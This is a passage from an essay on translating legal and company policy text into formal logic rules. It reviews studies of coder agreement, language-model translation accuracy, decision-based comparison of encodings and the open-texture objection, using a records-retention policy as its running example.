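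Checking the rules also takes time. In *PolicyKG*, Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya (2026) extracted 443 rules from 81 pages of one university's policies. At the same density, 500 pages would contain about 2,700 rules. If a lawyer needs five minutes to compare each rule with its clause, the review takes 225 hours, or six working weeks. Policy changes add to the work. The system for British Coal's compensation claims had to handle as many as 100 changes a year, and someone has to encode and review each one.

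Skipping the review can be much more expensive. Witt and colleagues cite Australia's "robodebt" system, which matched data automatically to find people who had been overpaid welfare. Legal errors in the code led the government to raise hundreds of thousands of wrong debts, and the resulting class action ended in a settlement worth more than 1.8 billion dollars.

### Whether two people write the same rules

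A team can finish sooner than one person, but only if its members write rules that fit together. Witt and colleagues tested this with three legally trained research assistants who had already worked together on a larger coding project. Each assistant spent up to 7.5 hours a week for two weeks encoding provisions of the Australian Copyright Act in Turnip, the language for defeasible deontic logic. In the first week they worked alone on four exceptions to copyright infringement, such as fair dealing for research or study. They began the second week by agreeing on a list of atoms, which took two hours, and then separately encoded three other provisions.

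To compare two coders, the researchers divided the number of atoms or rules they shared by the average number each had written. If A and B are the two coders' sets of rules, their similarity is:

2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The 2025 preprint describes a follow-up on the same act. The researchers trained eight law students in Dhaka to build atoms from the subject, predicate and object of each sentence. In two groups of four, the students encoded some provisions while being monitored by the researchers, then encoded others without monitoring.

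| Coders | How they worked | Atoms in common | Rules in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three research assistants | Alone | 4.27% (39.62%) | 0% (16.85%) |
| Three research assistants | Alone, after agreeing on atoms | 57.64% (84.86%) | 1.01% (38.72%) |
| Two groups of students | Monitored | 88.9% (97.53%) | 86.7% (about 97%) |
| Two groups of students | Unmonitored | 46.83% (58.22%) | 18.05% (37.5%) |

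The figures in brackets are more lenient measures of similarity. For the research assistants, they show the similarity after the researchers had tidied up the names and repaired faulty rules. For the students, they count atoms and rules as shared if they have the same meaning, even when the wording differs.

Agreeing on atoms beforehand seems to help a lot, but the provisions also changed between the two weeks, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The preprint concludes that its method drastically improves agreement, but the very high figures come only from the sessions that the researchers monitored. Without monitoring, the groups shared fewer than two rules in five even by the generous count, even though they had already practised. All these percentages are imprecise, because one experiment had only three coders and the other only two groups.

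Many of the differences were harmless. A coder can write "if A or B, then C" as one rule or as two. One part of the act grants a right over literary works "other than a computer program". One assistant put "not a computer program" into the rule's condition, while another wrote a separate exception and ranked it above the rule. The assistants also divided the text differently, with one using a single atom for "research or study" and another using eight.

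Other differences could matter in court. The act lists five factors that "shall" be considered in deciding whether a use is fair. Two assistants encoded these as obligations, but one encoded them as ordinary facts, which removed the duty to consider them. Using a single atom for "research or study" was also risky, because an Australian court had examined separately whether an activity was research and whether it was study. A coder could not learn this from the statute alone.

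Agreement doesn't prove that a rule is right, either. The act defines copyright as a set of exclusive rights "unless the contrary intention appears". Under the preprint's own sample encoding, no copyright subsists in the work if a contrary intention appears. A more natural reading is that "copyright" then means something else in that passage. If both groups had followed the sample, they would have agreed on an encoding that was probably wrong.

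### Translation by language models

Horner and colleagues gave language models short pieces of the complaints code, with three worked examples and step-by-step instructions, and compared the results with the experts' encoding. The models, which included GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, labelled every obligation, permission and prohibition correctly. They did less well on whole rules. A rule counted as a full match only if its conditions and its conclusion had the same meaning as those of an expert rule:

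- The best recall was 69.23 per cent, which means that the models reproduced at most 36 of the 52 expert rules.
- The best precision was 80.56 per cent, so in the most accurate set about one rule in five had no full match.

These figures probably understate what the models could do, because the scoring matched each expert rule to at most one generated rule, so a model that correctly split an expert rule into two lost marks. Also, if a customer asks for urgent treatment, the code requires the supplier to explain how it prioritises complaints. The expert encoding has no rule for this, and when some models added one, the scoring counted it as an error.

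Other errors were real and are easy to miss when checking one rule at a time. The code lets a supplier close a complaint if the customer agrees or if the supplier has complied with certain other clauses. The models created atoms for compliance with those clauses but never wrote a rule to establish them, so that part of the permission could never apply. They also used different names for the same thing, such as "resolveIn15Days" and "resolvedBy15Days". In the records policy, this would happen if r3 required "releasedInWriting" while the release system supplied "writtenRelease". Every rule would look correct, but the company would never delete a released record. When the researchers gave the models a list of earlier atoms to reuse, the models put them in the wrong places.

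Kaewsawee and colleagues tried a longer text with a much weaker model, Mistral 7B. Their pipeline sorts sentences into obligations, permissions and prohibitions, turns them into logical formulas and produces checks that a program can run against a database. On a consumer graphics card it processed all 81 pages in 35 minutes, whereas a person working at the anecdotal rate would need 16 to 20 days. It assigned the right type to 86.9 per cent of the rules. It did worst on permissions, classifying 22 of the 75 as obligations, so a clause that lets staff keep a record could become a duty to keep it.

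Results can also get much worse when the drafting style changes. On a set of lease contracts, the same classifier scored 0.038 out of 1 for permissions. Leases often grant permission with the phrase "shall be entitled to", and the model treated "shall" as marking an obligation. A company whose departments draft in different styles should therefore test a translator on each department's documents. The project that built the pipeline also produced the reference answers for the university's database checks, so an independent test might give a lower score there too.

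Both studies leave out the superiority relation between rules, which matters most for resolving conflicts. Horner and colleagues did not ask the models for one because their text contained few cases that needed it. Kaewsawee and colleagues recorded 12 overrides among the 443 rules, but their system doesn't reason with them. We therefore don't know how well a model would rank r1 and r2. In this case the policy text doesn't specify which rule prevails, so even a perfect translator would have to guess or ask.

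Commercial interest in such translation is growing. In *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment*, Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal (2026) generate rules from health insurance plans to help human reviewers see which passages bear on a medical procedure. They report that this cut the cost of running the language model by 44 per cent and improved the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 4.5 per cent. One of the three works at Optum AI and the data are internal, so the results are best treated as a vendor's claims until someone else repeats the test. The saving also covers only running the system. To train the component that finds the relevant passages, about 20 certified coding experts went through 172 plan documents and produced over 1.8 million labelled pairs of procedures and passages.

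### Comparing encodings by their decisions

An auditor wants to know whether two encodings decide cases alike, but the percentage of shared rules measures only how alike they look. The two encodings of the records policy compared earlier, one with separate exceptions and one with two long rules, share no rules, so their similarity is 0 per cent, yet they give the same answers when all the facts are known. If two coders write r1 and r2 in the same way, but one encodes r3 as a duty to delete and the other as a defeater that only lifts the ban, their encodings share two rules out of three, a similarity of 67 per cent, but give different answers for every released record.

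Vernie and Grabmair (2026) found the same thing on a larger scale in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*. They had nine frontier language models formalise ten provisions of European Union law, and looked for cases where two formalisations gave different answers. Pairs of formalisations with largely the same structure still gave different answers on many cases.

Their method treats each encoding as a function from facts to a yes or no. For the two coders who disagree about r3, let f₁ and f₂ be the answers to "must the company delete the record?" Under the usual proof condition, a defeater leaves the company with no duty after a release, so:

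- f₁ = c ∧ (¬h ∨ g)
- f₂ = c ∧ ¬h

The encodings disagree exactly when one function is true and the other is false. Here that happens when c ∧ h ∧ g is true, meaning the account is closed, someone placed the record on hold, and counsel has released it. A solver can find all such combinations, each reduced to the fewest facts that force a disagreement. A language model then turns a selection of them into short scenarios that a lawyer can judge. The legal department would only have to say whether the company must delete a record after counsel has released it, and nobody at the company would have to read a formula.

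Some of the disagreements that Vernie and Grabmair found were over open legal questions. The EU's AI Act prohibits certain uses of AI, and the models split evenly over whether the ban covers a system that uses biometric data to sort people by race for law enforcement. Legal commentators are also divided. A better model would not necessarily settle such a question, although it might be better at recognising that the question is open.

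The method has two limitations. A language model decides which parts of two encodings refer to the same concept, and the researchers could check only that its matches were consistent, not that they were correct. The comparison also stops at the most detailed level that both encodings share. If one coder leaves "written release" as a single atom and another defines it as an entry in the release system, the solver treats the phrase as one shared fact, so the comparison would not show that the two coders would treat the message "fine to let that one go" differently.

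### Is there a correct encoding?

Critics of legal formalisation argue that when two encodings disagree, there is no correct answer to check them against. Ordinary words have an open texture, meaning that they have clear cases and borderline cases, and no definition anticipates all of the borderline ones. Someone who turns a clause into rules has to decide some of these cases, so every encoding is an interpretation. Philip Leith raised an objection of principle to logic programs for law in 1986, when the British Nationality Act program was new.

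The objection is strong for statutes. Witt and colleagues explain that only the courts can conclusively interpret an Australian statute, and they do so only when there is a real dispute to decide, so a coder can't ask them in advance what a phrase means. Horner and colleagues accept that a true reference encoding will therefore not exist in some jurisdictions, even though their own evaluation requires one.

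Formalisation can still be useful despite this objection. A clerk who applies clause 2.5 also has to interpret "written release", and usually leaves no record of how she did it, whereas an encoding makes the interpretation visible. But the objection does show that a company shouldn't present its rule base as the plain meaning of the policy, and that it needs a way to handle phrases that rules can't settle.

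One way to handle a vague term is to leave it undecided. The research assistants marked such atoms with an asterisk and a note that a person had to make the judgement. The records program could treat g this way, applying r3 only after counsel had confirmed the release and never inferring the release from a chat message. This works well if borderline cases are rare. If counsel has to confirm hundreds of releases a week, people will start to approve them without checking them, and the log will record human judgements that nobody made.

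The company can also encode only the clauses that could lead to an irreversible act, since most of a 500-page policy set never will. If the clauses on deleting and preserving records fill 20 pages, a coder could encode them in four or five days, and lawyers would have time to check every rule. The risk is that an encoded clause conflicts with one that was left out. For example, someone who encodes only the Records Policy and the Legal Hold Procedure will miss the marketing guideline on premium customers. Searching the remaining documents for any mention of deleting or keeping records would reduce this risk, and a language model could do much of the searching.

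Many problems arise because lawyers finish the text before anyone tries to encode it. According to *Catala* (2021), the paper on the programming language of that name, lawyers in French government agencies write a detailed specification of the law, and programmers then turn it into code, often without going back to the statute. The paper recommends that both work together from the start, with the programmers writing the code and the lawyers watching and reviewing as they do. In a company, the drafter of r2 could be in the room when the encoder asks whether that rule outranks r1, and could add the missing sentence to the policy the same day.

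Witt and colleagues warn, however, that drafting for a machine may push drafters towards strict categories where a flexible standard would be fairer. For example, "Counsel may release a hold when it is no longer needed" is hard to encode, but replacing it with "holds expire after two years" would allow evidence to be destroyed in any lawsuit that lasts longer.

The best reply to the objection is that a company wrote its policy and can decide what it means, whereas coders of statutes cannot decide what a statute means. If two coders disagree about clause 2.5, the company's head of legal can choose a reading, which then becomes the policy. The cases where several encodings give different results would make a good list of questions for her.

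The company can define "written release", but it can't decide what evidence a court is entitled to see, so its reading of r2 has to satisfy outside law. The company also has a motive to choose convenient readings. If it deletes the file, the other side complains, and the head of legal only then decides that a chat message counts as a release, an auditor should give the ruling little weight. The company should therefore date each ruling, record who made it, and apply it only to later cases, as it would with an amendment.

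### Policies and statutes

Most of the evidence comes from legislation, and it isn't clear how far it applies to company policy. Witt and colleagues found that provisions are easiest to encode when they are prescriptive, transactional and self-contained, and harder when they contain vague terms or open-ended lists or depend on case law. Clause r4 is close to the ideal because it names an event, an act and a deadline, and many policies consist largely of such clauses. The university's policies also caused few logical problems. Kaewsawee and colleagues searched all 443 rules for statements that go beyond first-order logic, such as rules that quantify over other rules, and found none.

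But companies often draft less carefully than legislatures. Translation into logical formulas failed for about a fifth of the university's rules, most often because a sentence was too long or combined several rules. One sentence, for example, lets students join a waiting list, requires the office to serve them in order, and makes an exception for requests by email. Company policies also have no body of court decisions to clarify their wording. People coding the Copyright Act could consult case law and learn that "research" and "study" have different meanings, but the only people who know what a policy phrase like "fine to let that one go" was meant to achieve may have left the company.

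Policies are probably easier to encode than statutes if their owners will answer questions and rewrite clauses, and harder if the encoder gets only the documents. None of these studies tests this directly by having the same people encode both kinds of text. They also don't measure how long lawyers need to review the rules, how many errors the lawyers catch, or how much work the rules cause in the second and third year.

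To collect some of this evidence before committing itself, a company could have two people separately encode the 20 pages on records, log their hours, and run both versions on a few hundred past cases. The number of cases where the two versions give different results, and the time the legal department needs to settle them, would be a better guide to the company's own costs than a rate of four or five pages a day.
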